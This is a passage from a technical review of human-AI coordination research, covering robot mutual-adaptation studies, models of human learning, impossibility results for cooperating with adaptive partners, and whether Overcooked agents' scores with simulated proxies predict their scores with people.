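*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes the experiments in full. A person and a robot have to carry a table through a door and must first turn it one way or the other. Turning it so that the robot faces the door is better, because the robot's sensor then has a clear view of the exit. Participants did not know this, and the researchers encouraged them to prefer the other direction by telling them that the table was already turned slightly that way.

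Participants did the task on a screen, clicking a button to choose a direction. A video then showed the table turning if the robot had chosen the same direction, or staying still if it hadn't. After the researchers excluded people who preferred the robot's direction from the start, 69 participants remained, each working with one of three robots. One robot always tried to turn the table its own way. Another learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them, a method called cross-training. The third used the adaptation model.

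With the model-based robot, 57% of people switched to the better direction, compared with 26% after cross-training (p = 0.036). Everyone switched with the fixed robot because they couldn't finish the task otherwise, but they trusted it less than the model-based one (p = 0.048).

These results support the robot's strategy more than they support the model of people. The cross-trained robot had learned to do what each person wanted, so people had little reason to change. A direct test of the model would compare its predictions with each person's choices.

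A pilot study with 30 people exposed a fault in an early version, which had a memory of one step ($k = 1$). In 23% of the samples, the person and the robot kept switching modes at the same time. The robot had just been following the person's original mode when they returned to it, so it wrongly classified them as adaptable. A memory of three steps solved this. Longer memories require more computation, because the number of states the robot has to plan for grows exponentially with $k$.

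### Adaptability that depends on experience

The model treats each person's adaptability as constant, but two follow-up experiments suggest that people's willingness to switch depends on what they have learned about the robot.

In one study, 43 people did the table task in two parts, and the robot discarded its estimate of their adaptability between the parts. Everyone who had switched to the robot's direction in the first part followed it again in the second. Only 13% of those who hadn't switched in the first part did so in the second, even though they now trusted the robot more.

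In the other, 58 people did the table task and then had to pass the robot in a hallway, each on a different side. Of those who had held out with the table, 79% held out again, while only half of those who had switched switched again. Many who had held out expected the robot to give in again. One wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

Some people had apparently learned to be stubborn because the robot was flexible. A simulated person with a constant $\alpha$ and a three-step memory can't learn this, and behaves the same in the twentieth trial as in the first. It is closer to a history-reading proxy with a very short memory than to an adaptive one. Nikolaidis and colleagues suspect that people become less adaptable as they come to see the robot as more adaptable. This would be a natural rule for changing $\alpha$ between rounds, but they leave it for future work.

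*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applied the model to robots that a person partly steers, and *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2025) still cites the model as a guide for research on mutual adaptation.

### Modeling what a person believes

People may also change their behavior because their beliefs have changed. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, give a simulated person an internal model $\theta_t$, such as an estimate of how strongly a robot arm responds to commands. The person's actions depend on this estimate, and the estimate depends on what the person has seen:

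$$P(u_t \mid x_t; \theta_t) \propto \exp\big[Q(x_t, u_t; \theta_t)\big], \qquad \theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_0, x_{0:t+1}, u_{0:t}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the world, $u_t$ is the person's action, and $Q$ measures how good that action looks to someone with beliefs $\theta_t$. The function $f$ is the learning rule.

Suppose a robot arm drifts 10 cm to the left on every movement, and a new user expects no drift. After each movement, the user closes 20% of the gap between the drift they expected and the drift they saw. After three movements, they expect about 4.9 cm. If the robot exaggerates its drift to 20 cm for those three movements, they expect about 9.8 cm, which is close to the normal drift of 10 cm. A robot that plans with this learning rule can discover that exaggeration speeds up learning. A robot that plans with a static proxy would gain nothing by exaggerating, because the proxy's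 expectations never change.

Tian and colleagues used a neural network for the learning rule $f$ instead of choosing the rule by hand. They trained it to maximize the probability of the actions in recordings of people learning. This is difficult because the recordings include people's actions but not their beliefs. To make it manageable, they assumed that the arm's physics were linear and that the person's reward was quadratic, which gives a formula for the best action under any belief. They tested the method on simulated learners whose beliefs they knew, and found that the network's estimates of those beliefs improved as it predicted the learners' actions better.

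In the test with real people, participants used finger gestures in front of a webcam to guide a robot arm to four targets. The researchers gave the arm a constant bias in one direction. They fitted the learning rule to recordings of 12 people who practiced without help, then tested it with 10 others. Each of the 10 used the arm with and without the robot's teaching, with the bias in a different direction each time. Their commands were significantly closer to optimal with teaching (p = 0.001), and the robot did exaggerate its bias early on. But they didn't feel they had performed better or understood the robot better.

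The robot's guidance stayed on throughout the teaching condition, so the study doesn't show how well people would have steered on their own afterward. The fitted rule also describes an average learner, and all 22 participants had technical backgrounds. Most importantly for proxies, the people were learning how a machine moves. The model assumes that they don't reason about what the robot might choose to do, whereas a player in Overcooked has to learn a partner's habits. Applying the method to Overcooked would require replacing the beliefs about physics with beliefs about the partner's policy, and the linear formulas probably wouldn't apply.

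One simulation shows why it matters whether a robot expects a person to learn. A simulated person wants to put an object in one of three trays, but only one tray has room, and only the robot knows which. A robot that expected the person to learn made a strong effort early on and changed the person's mind. A robot that assumed the person's goal was fixed pulled against them for a while, then gave up and let them steer.

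### Hidden strategies that shift between rounds

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, don't specify what the partner believes. Their agent learns to summarize the partner's current strategy as a hidden variable $z$ and to predict how it will change after each round:

$$z_{k+1} \sim f(z_k, \tau_k),$$

where $\tau_k$ is the record of round $k$. Since $\tau_k$ includes the agent's own actions, the agent can influence what the partner does next.

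An air hockey opponent might always shoot at the side that the agent left open last time. An agent that treats the shots as random will block about half of them. An agent that has learned the pattern can leave the left side open on purpose and be ready to block the next shot there. In tests on several simulated tasks and a real air hockey game, Xie and colleagues' method outperformed the alternatives and learned to influence the other player.

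As Tian and colleagues point out, this kind of model lets the strategy change only between rounds, and the numbers in $z$ have no set meaning. An agent can use them to steer a partner toward a strategy that earns more reward, but it can't deliberately correct a specific mistaken belief. The agent also has to learn $f$ from a series of rounds with a partner who adapts, and a person may not have the patience for enough of them.

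### Why no agent can learn to work with every adaptive partner

These methods all assume something about how partners change. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that some such assumption is unavoidable.

Alice and Bob play a repeated game in which each chooses from $N$ options, and they score 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Alice is the agent. Her *regret* is the long-run average score she could have had by sticking with the best single option from the start, minus the average she actually gets.

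Some partners are impossible to learn to cooperate with. If Bob permanently stops cooperating after one wrong choice by Alice, she may ruin the partnership before she has learned anything. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider only partners who forgive, whatever has happened so far. This means that if Alice commits to an option for good, her long-run average payoff is the same as if she had chosen it from the beginning.

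Even so, for any learning algorithm $\pi$ that Alice uses and any $N \geq 3$, there is a forgiving partner $\phi$ with whom

$$\text{regret}(\pi, \phi) \geq \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right]^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as we like. With ten options, there is always a forgiving partner with whom Alice loses at least about 0.32 points per round compared with the best single option. This minimum approaches 0.5 as the number of options grows.

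For each kind of algorithm, the proof constructs a partner that defeats it. Suppose Alice eventually settles on one option. Bob chooses at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he matches her every time if she picks the option she was least likely to settle on, but any other option matches only one time in ten. Alice has probably settled on one of those other options, and she never finds out that a different one would have always worked.

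If Alice never stops exploring, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with an option, chooses at random for that long, and then starts to match her. If she tries each option for 10 rounds, he waits until round 11, and extending her trials to 100 rounds makes him wait until round 101. Any option would have worked if she had stayed with it, but she almost always leaves too early. For algorithms that might either stop exploring or continue forever, the proof combines the two constructions.

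No person would behave like this Bob, who knows Alice's algorithm and plans around it. In some cases, no computer could carry out his strategy, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether the result holds when both players are limited to computable strategies. But ordinary learners can cause a milder form of the same problem. A learner using *fictitious play*, a classic rule, responds to whatever its partner has done most often so far. If Alice has chosen one option 100 times and then changes to another, such a partner won't join her until she has chosen the new one 101 times. The longer they have played, the longer she has to wait to find out whether a change would work.

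### Assumptions that make cooperation learnable

Existing algorithms can guarantee Alice no regret if each option's average payoff becomes clear within a fixed time, whatever has happened before. A partner who remembers only the last few moves satisfies this condition, unlike one who uses fictitious play, so the bounded-memory model avoids the impossibility result.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest two other restrictions, both based on the idea that a partner adapts for good reasons. One is that Bob uses a complicated adaptive strategy only if he expects it to score higher than any simpler one. The other is a *cognitive hierarchy*. Partners at level 0 don't adapt, those at level 1 respond as well as they can to level 0, those at level 2 respond to the levels below them, and so on. These restrictions would rule out many of the strange partners in the proofs, but Loftin and Oliehoek don't provide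 an algorithm that is guaranteed to succeed under either.

### NestRL: partners that learn to adapt, then freeze

In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) used such a hierarchy to train agents for a version of Overcooked. A divider separates the players, who can make any of three salads: lettuce and onion, potato and broccoli, or tomato and carrot. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side. The players can't talk, so they have to agree on a recipe through their actions. A round lasts at most 40 timesteps, and each pair plays five rounds in a row.

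Training has three levels:

1. The researchers write three simple programs by hand. Each always makes the same salad, whatever its partner does.
2. They train a set of partners with these programs through reinforcement learning. Since a partner doesn't know which program it will meet, it has to learn to recognize the recipe and help with it. The researchers then freeze these partners.
3. They train the final agent with ten of the frozen partners.

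The level-1 partners have frozen parameters, but they keep their memory across the five rounds of a block, so their behavior can change in response to the agent. This makes them adaptive proxies within a block. Their memory resets when the block ends.

Biswas and colleagues compared this nested training with ordinary training, in which an agent learns only with the hand-written programs. They tested six agent designs that can all infer something about their partner from memory. LILI is Xie and colleagues' method. LIAM and LIAMX also learn to predict what the partner sees and does, but LIAM clears its memory after each round while LIAMX keeps it for all five. The table shows how often agents completed a salad with adaptive partners they had not met before.

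| Agent design | Trained with fixed partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| NestRL's own design | 63% | 82% |

The five existing designs succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners, but only 35–56% with adaptive ones. After nested training, they reached 68–92%. Since the design stays the same within each row, the choice of training partners must account for most of the improvement.

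The test favors nested training in one respect, because the test partners learned from the same three programs as the training partners and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers reduced this overlap by choosing sets of partners that worked badly with each other. PPO_BC had a similar advantage when Carroll and colleagues tested it with H_Proxy.

### Followers who wait for each other

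The low scores after ordinary training fit the earlier Coordination Ring example, where training with fixed partners produced an agent that always gives way. The adaptive test partners learned the same way, so each player waits for the other to choose a recipe.

Biswas and colleagues' records of the games support this account. When an adaptive partner played with a hand-written program, it committed to a recipe after the program in 85.5% of rounds. The NestRL agent, which had trained with partners that wait, committed first in 79.6% of rounds. When it did, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe 84% of the time. The agents with ordinary training committed first in only 23–46% of rounds. (These figures leave out rounds in which nobody plated a salad, so they miss the worst deadlocks.)

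If the main problem is that nobody leads, a stubborn agent should do well. Biswas and colleagues don't report how the hand-written programs score with the adaptive test partners, but we can estimate this because a success counts for both partners. Agents that learned from these programs succeed with them about 95% of the time, and the test partners learned in the same way. A program that always makes tomato and carrot salad should therefore succeed with the test partners at a similar rate, which would match or beat most of the agents in the table. The language model GPT-6.1, untrained in the game, reached 89% in this kitchen. Taking the lead helps an agent succeed with these partners, and it doesn't require modeling how they adapt.

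### Partners who can't follow every lead

A second kitchen is a better test because a stubborn agent usually fails there. It has six salads in three pairs, and each partner can make only the two salads in one pair, so the agent has to find out which pair its partner can make. An agent that always made the same salad would suit only a third of the partners.

The NestRL agent succeeded 77% of the time in this kitchen. The other five designs, with ordinary training, reached 28–41%, and GPT-6.1 reached 33%. Biswas and colleagues didn't repeat the nested training for the other designs here, so differences in design may explain part of the gap.

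They describe the agent's behavior as probing. It picks up an ingredient, holds it and watches the partner. The partner picked up an ingredient of its own after a median of 12 timesteps if it could use the agent's, and 29 if it couldn't. When the agent's first ingredient was wrong, it switched to a suitable one 61% of the time. It then completed the salad in only 21% of those rounds, and it never succeeded without switching.

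Probing within a round explains few of the successes, because the agent's first ingredient was already suitable in 87% of rounds, while a random choice would be right only a third of the time. One likely reason is that the agent remembers earlier rounds. If it guessed in the first round of each block and always chose correctly in the other four, its average would be (1/3 + 4)/5, or about 87%. The researchers don't break the figure down by round, so this is only a possible explanation, but it would mean that the agent learns about its partner mostly between rounds. GPT-6.1, which received a summary of earlier rounds, improved from 16% in the first round to 46% in the fifth.

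Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) developed a similar method in *ConventionPlay*. They also train an agent with adaptive partners that can follow only some of the possible conventions, but they add fixed partners, so the agent has to find out whether its partner can follow before it decides to lead. The adaptive partners adjust within a single round, and the method uses no human data.

### Agents that train together

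A more obvious way to give an agent an adaptive partner is to train two agents together, so that each keeps adjusting to the other. Biswas and colleagues trained nine pairs this way. The agents succeeded 100% of the time with their own training partners but only 18.75% of the time with agents from other pairs. Even agents that had settled on the same salad often failed together, so they must also have relied on habits specific to their pair, such as particular timings or movements.

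Nested training largely avoids private codes between an agent and its partner. Both players have to adjust to form a new code, and the partners in nested training are frozen. The nested agents' success rates fell by only 5 to 28 percentage points when they moved from familiar partners to new ones.

Biswas and colleagues also prove that nested training can't produce private codes, but the proof needs strong assumptions. The hand-written programs must contain no such codes, a single policy must be able to cooperate perfectly with every frozen partner, and the trained agent must find such a policy. The real agents had success rates of 68–92%, so at best they come close to perfect cooperation.

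### The study with 25 people

Biswas and colleagues then tested two agents with 25 people recruited through Prolific. Each person played two blocks of five rounds with each agent, in an order that varied between people. Teams with the NestRL agent completed 79.6% of the salads, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE, which had trained with fixed partners (p = .024). People also rated the NestRL agent as more adaptive.

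This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training partners. Both agents have the same neural network, but PACE is also trained to identify which partner it is playing with and earns a bonus for doing so accurately. Either addition could have affected the results with people.

The simulations suggest that the training partners matter more than the additional goals. With adaptive test partners, NestRL's design scored 63% after training with fixed partners, while PACE scored 56%. Nested training then raised NestRL's design to 82%. Of the 26-point gap between the two agents in the study, the additional goals would account for about 7 points and the training partners for about 19. This division is rough because each design had its own set of test partners. Giving people two versions of the NestRL agent, one from each kind of training, would have been more informative. The version trained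 with fixed partners was also a stronger baseline than PACE in simulation.

Success rates with the NestRL agent rose over the five rounds of a block, while those with PACE stayed about the same. The difference between the trends was significant (p = .008). The researchers attribute the rise to the agent adapting to the person, but people may also have learned to follow an agent that usually leads. General practice with the game can't easily explain the difference, because it would have helped with both agents.

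The warm-up may have contributed to this. Before the main rounds, everyone played two blocks with rule-based partners. If those partners kept to one recipe, like the programs used in training, people had just spent ten rounds learning to follow, which would help an agent that leads. A similar effect appeared in the opposite direction in the hallway experiment, where people who had just worked with a robot that gave way expected it to do so again.

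The NestRL partners learned to adapt through reinforcement learning, not from data on how people learn. They wait because waiting earned more reward with three inflexible programs. People might wait less, change their minds more slowly or insist on a favorite recipe. The study shows that an agent trained with these partners can work well with people, but not that the partners adapt as people do. Biswas and colleagues plan to add partner models based on human data.

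### What each design needs

The designs differ in where the rule for adapting comes from.

| Design | What changes in the partner | Source of the rule | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded-memory model | Choice of mode | Researchers assume it | None in advance, since the robot estimates adaptability during the task |
| Tian and colleagues | Beliefs about the robot | A network learns it from recordings | Recordings of people while they learn |
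| Xie and colleagues | Hidden strategy | The agent learns it during play | A long series of rounds, if the partner is a person |
| NestRL | Choice of recipe within a block of five rounds | Reinforcement learning with hand-written programs | None |

An assumed rule needs the least data, but it can be wrong in ways the robot won't detect. A fitted rule can correct such mistakes, but only for the kinds of people and agents in the recordings. Reinforcement learning needs neither an assumed rule nor recordings, but how the partner adapts then depends on which programs the researchers chose to start with.

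A fairly small experiment could show which rules resemble people. Suppose an agent walks clockwise around Coordination Ring for several rounds and then switches to counterclockwise for good. The table shows how many counterclockwise rounds a person would see before switching too, under three rules: a bounded-memory rule with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a memory of three rounds, a belief that starts at even odds and moves 20% of the way toward the observed direction after each round, and fictitious play.

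| Rule | After 5 clockwise rounds | After 20 clockwise rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory (average) | 3 | 3 |
| Gradual belief change | 3 | 4 |
| Fictitious play | 6 | 21 |

If people took much longer to change after 20 rounds than after 5, a proxy would need to remember the whole partnership, and an agent would have to keep trying a new convention for a long time. If they took about the same time, a short memory might be enough, and people would also come closer to meeting the condition under which existing algorithms can learn to cooperate. NestRL's partners couldn't take part in the 20-round version of this test because their memory ends after five rounds.

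## Whether scores with proxies predict scores with people

Even when a proxy moves or learns like a person, the agent that scores best with it can differ from the one that scores best with people. To check, researchers have to score the same agents with both. In most studies that do this, the researchers are trying to show that a new training method works, so they examine the agent more closely than the proxy. Their results still provide some evidence about the proxies.

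### What a valid test needs

The same trained agents should play with the proxy and with people, in the same kitchens and for the same length of time. Training new agents with the same method isn't enough, because two training runs can produce agents with different conventions.

Let $S_k(\pi, H)$ and $S_k(\pi, P)$ be agent $\pi$'s average scores in round $k$ with the proxy and with people. The gap in that round is

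$$G_k(\pi) = S_k(\pi, H) - S_k(\pi, P).$$

The average of $G_k$ over all rounds is the level gap, and the change in $G_k$ from one round to the next shows whether the proxy misses people's learning or fatigue.

An average over rounds can hide this last kind of error. In the earlier example of an agent that always circles clockwise, people matched it 50% of the time in the first round, 97% in the fifth and 81% overall. A static proxy that matched it 81% of the time would have no level gap, but it would be 31 percentage points too high in the first round and 16 too low in the fifth. To detect such errors, researchers need to have people play several rounds with the same agent and to report the score of each round.

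Comparing how agents rank with proxies and with people takes more than two or three agents, because a random guess orders two agents correctly half the time and three agents one time in six, but five agents only one time in 120. The ranking with people also has to be reliable. If one half of the participants did best with one agent and the other half with another, no proxy could match both. Researchers can check this by splitting the participants at random and comparing the rankings from the two halves.

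Finally, they should settle on the proxy and the scoring rule before they see the results with people. Otherwise they could try many combinations and keep one that fits by luck.

### Partners chosen for the responses they require

In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of test partner by how well each reproduced people's ranking of agents. They also built a new set of partners because they doubted that cloned models cover the range of human behavior.

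The researchers generated these partners much as HSP generates its training partners, by giving each one a private reward for game events. A partner might get 10 points for putting an ingredient in a pot and lose 20 for picking up a soup. At most three events can have a weight, and the game's own reward always has some weight too, which discourages sabotage. As in HSP, each partner trains with a second player rewarded only for the game's score, but the researchers also keep this second player as an approximate best response to the partner. They generated up to 194 candidates per kitchen and dropped any that couldn't complete a delivery with their own best response.

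Many of the remaining candidates test the same ability. Suppose one partner carries onions around the left side of the kitchen and another around the right, and neither ever serves a soup. They look different, but an agent that stays near the serving counter may do well with both. Wang and colleagues therefore chose partners whose *best responses* differed. For each best response $i$, they listed how often each event happens in a round, $\theta_i$, and measured the diversity of a set as

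$$\text{BR-Div} = \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j.$$

For two responses whose lists are scaled to length one, the determinant is $1 - c^2$, where $c$ is the similarity of the lists. The determinant is 0 if the responses are identical and 1 if they have no events in common. A search program drew many sets of partners, favoring those with large determinants, and kept the best one it found. The researchers then added earlier, weaker versions of the chosen partners. The two largest sets had 30 partners and the others had 20, and each agent played 50 rounds with each partner.

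### Scoring an agent against the best possible result

Average scores give most weight to partners with whom high scores are possible. Wang and colleagues instead divide an agent's score with partner $i$ by the score of that partner's best response:

$$\text{BR-Prox}_i = \frac{S(\pi, \pi_i)}{S(\text{BR}_i, \pi_i)}.$$

The following made-up example shows how this can change which agent comes first.

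| Agent | With a strong partner (best response scores 100) | With a weak partner (best response scores 40) | Average score | Average BR-Prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 55 | 0.625 |
| B | 70 | 36 | 53 | 0.80 |

Agent A has the higher average score only because it does so well with the strong partner. Agent B comes closer overall to the best possible score.

Wang and colleagues combine the results by averaging only the middle half. This protects the measure from a few extreme values, but an agent could fail completely in almost a quarter of the results without lowering its score. They also recommend reporting the spread of the results.

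Nobody can compute this measure for real people, because that would require training a best response with a live person for millions of moves. Researchers can therefore compare the generated partners with people by rank but not by level.

### How well the rankings matched

For the comparison with people, Wang and colleagues collected usable data from 145 participants aged 18 to 35, 70 of whom had played the commercial Overcooked game. Each participant played one round of 400 timesteps with each of seven agents in both Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, with kitchens and agents in random order. The researchers then compared the ranks of five of the methods.

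| Kitchen and partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit: people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Generated partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Cloned proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Self-play partners | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Coordination Ring: people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Generated partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
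| Cloned proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Self-play partners | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |

The last column is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods, then

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

In Counter Circuit, the cloned proxy ranked HSP two places too low and MEP two places too high, and it ranked the other three methods correctly. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so $r_s = 1 - 48/120 = 0.60$.

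The generated partners did better than the clone in Counter Circuit and exactly as well in the other kitchen. Their whole advantage comes from HSP and MEP swapping ranks. Ranks don't show the size of a lead, so this swap could reflect a large difference in scores or a near tie.

With five methods, high correlations can arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders, five have a correlation of at least 0.90 with the correct order, namely the correct order itself and the four that swap two neighbors. A random order would therefore reach at least 0.90 about 4% of the time. It would reach at least 0.60 in 17.5% of cases (21 of 120).

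Even these figures make the test look stricter than it was. Self-play scored lowest with every kind of partner, as earlier studies suggested it would, so the useful evidence is the order of the other four methods. Without self-play, the clone's correlation in Counter Circuit falls from 0.60 to 0.20. The 0.90 in Coordination Ring becomes 0.80, and 4 of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation at least that high. The generated partners' order matched people's exactly in Counter Circuit, but a random order of four methods would do so 1 time in 24.

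People also played with two agents that the table leaves out. Including them would have made the test much harder to pass by chance, because seven methods have 5,040 possible orders.

### Possible reasons for the match

The generated partners may favor HSP, because half of HSP's training partners are also produced using private rewards for game events. Wang and colleagues describe the two procedures as analogous. The GAMMA researchers had a similar concern, so they did not judge an agent trained with one clone by its score with another. Across nine kitchens and three population sizes, HSP came first with the generated partners in 13 of 27 comparisons. It also came first with people in Counter Circuit. A bias toward HSP would therefore have made the results with generated partners match the results with people more closely in that kitchen, even if the generated partners resembled people no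 better than the clone does.

The scoring rule may have contributed too. Dividing by the best response's score can change the order of agents when there are 20 test partners, but not when there is only one, such as a single clone. The rule could therefore have added to the difference between the generated set's ranking and the clone's. Ranking the agents by their average raw scores with the same 20 partners would show how much this mattered.

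The human ranking is also uncertain. Biswas and colleagues tested four of these methods with people in Counter Circuit, and COLE came first, followed by MEP, HSP and FCP. In Wang and colleagues' study with people, HSP came first, followed by FCP, MEP and COLE. The rank correlation between the two studies is −0.80, so a proxy that matched one ranking perfectly would disagree strongly with the other. Each group trained its own agents and recruited different people, and either difference could explain the disagreement. These rankings describe particular agents and participants, and may not hold for the methods in general.

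The kitchen also affects how well scores with proxies predict scores with people. In the Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages kitchens, Wang and colleagues found that the methods, including self-play, did about equally well with the generated partners. When agents are nearly tied, small random differences decide their ranks, so scores with even an excellent proxy could correlate weakly with scores with people. The methods' scores differed more in kitchens that required more sharing or offered several recipes.

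The generated partners differed from the clone in their variety. Both are fixed, so the better match in Counter Circuit does not show that a proxy needs to adapt. It also does not show that adaptation is unnecessary, because each person met each agent only once per kitchen and had little time to learn its habits. A static partner should do best under those conditions.

### Worse results with expert partners

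Wang and colleagues also split the generated partners at the median of their self-play scores. The agents generally did worse with the more skilled half, and larger training populations helped less with those partners. The researchers suggest that current methods don't produce enough skilled training partners with different styles.

"Worse" here means a smaller share of the best possible score, which can happen even when the team earns more points. If an agent scores 60 with a moderate partner and the best response to that partner scores 80, the agent gets 0.75. If it scores 90 with an expert and the best response to the expert scores 150, it gets 0.60.

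The same pattern could appear as a person improves. Early in a session, an agent may come close to the best result possible with a beginner. If it then fails to use the person's new skills, the score may still rise while the team falls further short of what it could do. Neither a test that ends after one round nor a proxy whose skill never changes would reveal this.

### Large errors in level, with the same winner

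*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* reports scores with both a cloned partner and people in all five standard kitchens. Its agent, IAD, has a manager that selects one of a few skills (six in most kitchens) and a second policy that carries out the selected skill. During training, the second policy receives a bonus for acting differently under different skills, because without one the skills may all end up producing the same behavior. With two equally likely skills, the bonus is zero if both lead to the same action and about 0.69 if one always moves left and the other always moves right.

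The comparison agent, HiPT, also has two levels but lacks this bonus. The table gives average scores, rounded to whole points.

| Kitchen | HiPT with clone | HiPT with people | IAD with clone | IAD with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 | 80 | 149 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 | 136 | 124 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 78 | 46 | 97 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 | 40 | 44 | 63 |
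| Forced Coordination | 25 | 20 | 35 | 35 |

IAD outscored HiPT in every kitchen, both with the clone and with people, although scores with the clone were often far from scores with people. In Asymmetric Advantages, both agents scored at least 70 points lower with the clone than with people, while in Coordination Ring both scored more than 30 points higher. The gap in Asymmetric Advantages was almost the same for the two agents, so IAD's lead was similar with the clone (58 points) and with people (62 points).

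The errors did not always cancel. In Counter Circuit, IAD led by about 9 points with the clone and 23 with people. In Cramped Room, its lead was about 56 points with the clone but 38 with people. The clone therefore predicted which agent would win but not reliably by how much. (The paper's text puts IAD's improvement over HiPT with people at 22% to 47%, but the scores in its table give about 30% to 75%.)

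FCP came second with the clone in all five kitchens, ahead of HiPT, but people never played with FCP. The researchers limited the study to two agents to avoid tiring the participants. The study therefore cannot show whether FCP, IAD's closest competitor, would rank the same with people.

The sessions were long enough for people to adapt. Each of the 24 participants who finished played with each agent for about 20 minutes, in random order. The researchers recorded every player's movements and rewards, but the paper gives only one average per agent and kitchen, with no measure of spread. People may have learned to work around HiPT's faults, or their practice may have helped IAD more, but the averages can't show whether either happened.

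### Agreement at the top of the list

Two other studies from 2026 tested more agents with people, but for less time each.

Zhang and colleagues developed Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which varies both the partners and the kitchens during training. They built a population of partners as in FCP, but across many randomly generated kitchens, and then trained a new agent with these partners in random kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating its partner's moves. It never trained in the five standard kitchens, whereas most of its competitors trained separately in each one.

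CECP still scored highest with both cloned partners and people, and its lead over each of the other five agents was significant with people. The main results average scores with the clone over five kitchens, but scores with people over only two, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. Comparisons of how high the scores are with each kind of partner should therefore use only those two kitchens.

Each of the 73 participants played only one game with each agent, so this design can't show how people adapt to an agent from one game to the next. It could show the effect of general practice, because the order was random and researchers could compare people's first games with their sixth. CECP also makes it possible to test for practice without using the score. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate a partner's skill from CECP's internal activity, and its estimates loosely matched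 how much Overcooked experience people reported. If people improve during a session, the estimates should be higher for those who played with CECP last.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* creates variety by making certain situations unattractive to the training partners. A partner loses reward whenever the game comes close to a chosen state $\tilde s$:

$$\tilde r = r - \alpha \sum_{\tilde s} \frac{1}{\lVert s - \tilde s \rVert + \epsilon}.$$

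Here $r$ is the game's reward, $s$ is the state just reached, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the penalty falls on a spot on the usual route, the partner learns to go another way. The program gradually avoids penalizing states that the task requires, such as picking up a dish. The final agent trains partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners, and earns only the game's reward.

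This agent came first in all five kitchens with both cloned partners and people. Forty people each played 35 one-minute rounds, one for every combination of seven methods and five kitchens, in an order balanced across participants. This gave them a good deal of practice with the game. But each person met a method only once in any kitchen, and the agent came from one of five training runs, so even someone who recognized a method's style would have had little chance to get used to a particular partner. The paper doesn't report how scores changed over the 35 rounds.

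The agent that scored highest with generated partners has also scored highest with people. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used a cooking game in which each agent sees only the area around itself. Its agent, PIP, learns to estimate the location of a partner it can't see. Following ZSC-Eval, the researchers generated 24 partners per kitchen and kept 12 with different behavior. In the most open kitchen, PIP averaged 249 points with these partners, compared with 166 for GOAT and 163 for GAMMA, two methods that train with generated partners. Sixty-six people then played once with each of the three agents and also scored highest with PIP.

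### Why the same winner is weak evidence

In all four papers, the winner is the method the paper introduces. Researchers usually improve a new method until it does well with simulated partners, and they have little reason to publish it if it fails with people. In the state-blocking study, for instance, the researchers used scores with simulated partners to tune the penalty separately for each kitchen. Agreement about the winner may therefore mean only that a carefully developed method beats older ones with almost any partner.

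The order of the older methods would be more informative, because the researchers had no stake in it. An appendix to the state-blocking paper gives some idea of that order with delivery counts from the games with people. Across the five kitchens, the average was 2.9 deliveries per round with the new agent, 2.6 with E3T (which trains with a partner that sometimes moves at random), 2.1 with MEP, 1.4 each with FCP and GAMMA, and 1.2 with self-play.

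When paired with simulated partners from other training runs of the same method, FCP averaged 76% of the self-play agent's score with itself across the kitchens, and E3T averaged 44%. With people, however, E3T's games had almost twice as many deliveries as FCP's. The rankings with simulated partners and with people seem to differ a lot just below first place.

The simulated partners here were other AI agents, so the reversal doesn't show that a cloned proxy would have made the same mistake. The paper also doesn't specify whether the counts include the person's deliveries. If they include only the agent's, FCP may simply have left more deliveries to its partner.

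### What single meetings leave out

Short interactions are also common in studies outside Overcooked. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works on AI systems that adapt to people or support such adaptation. In 23 of them, neither side adapted because the design involved only a single interaction. The AI adapted to people in 8 works, people adapted to the AI in 12, and both adapted in 7. Only 11 works observed more than one episode.

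These counts don't measure how common such designs are in the field, because Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, and some of the 50 are datasets or theories rather than experiments. Still, it is striking that almost half of the works they chose contain no adaptation, since they were looking specifically for adaptive collaboration.

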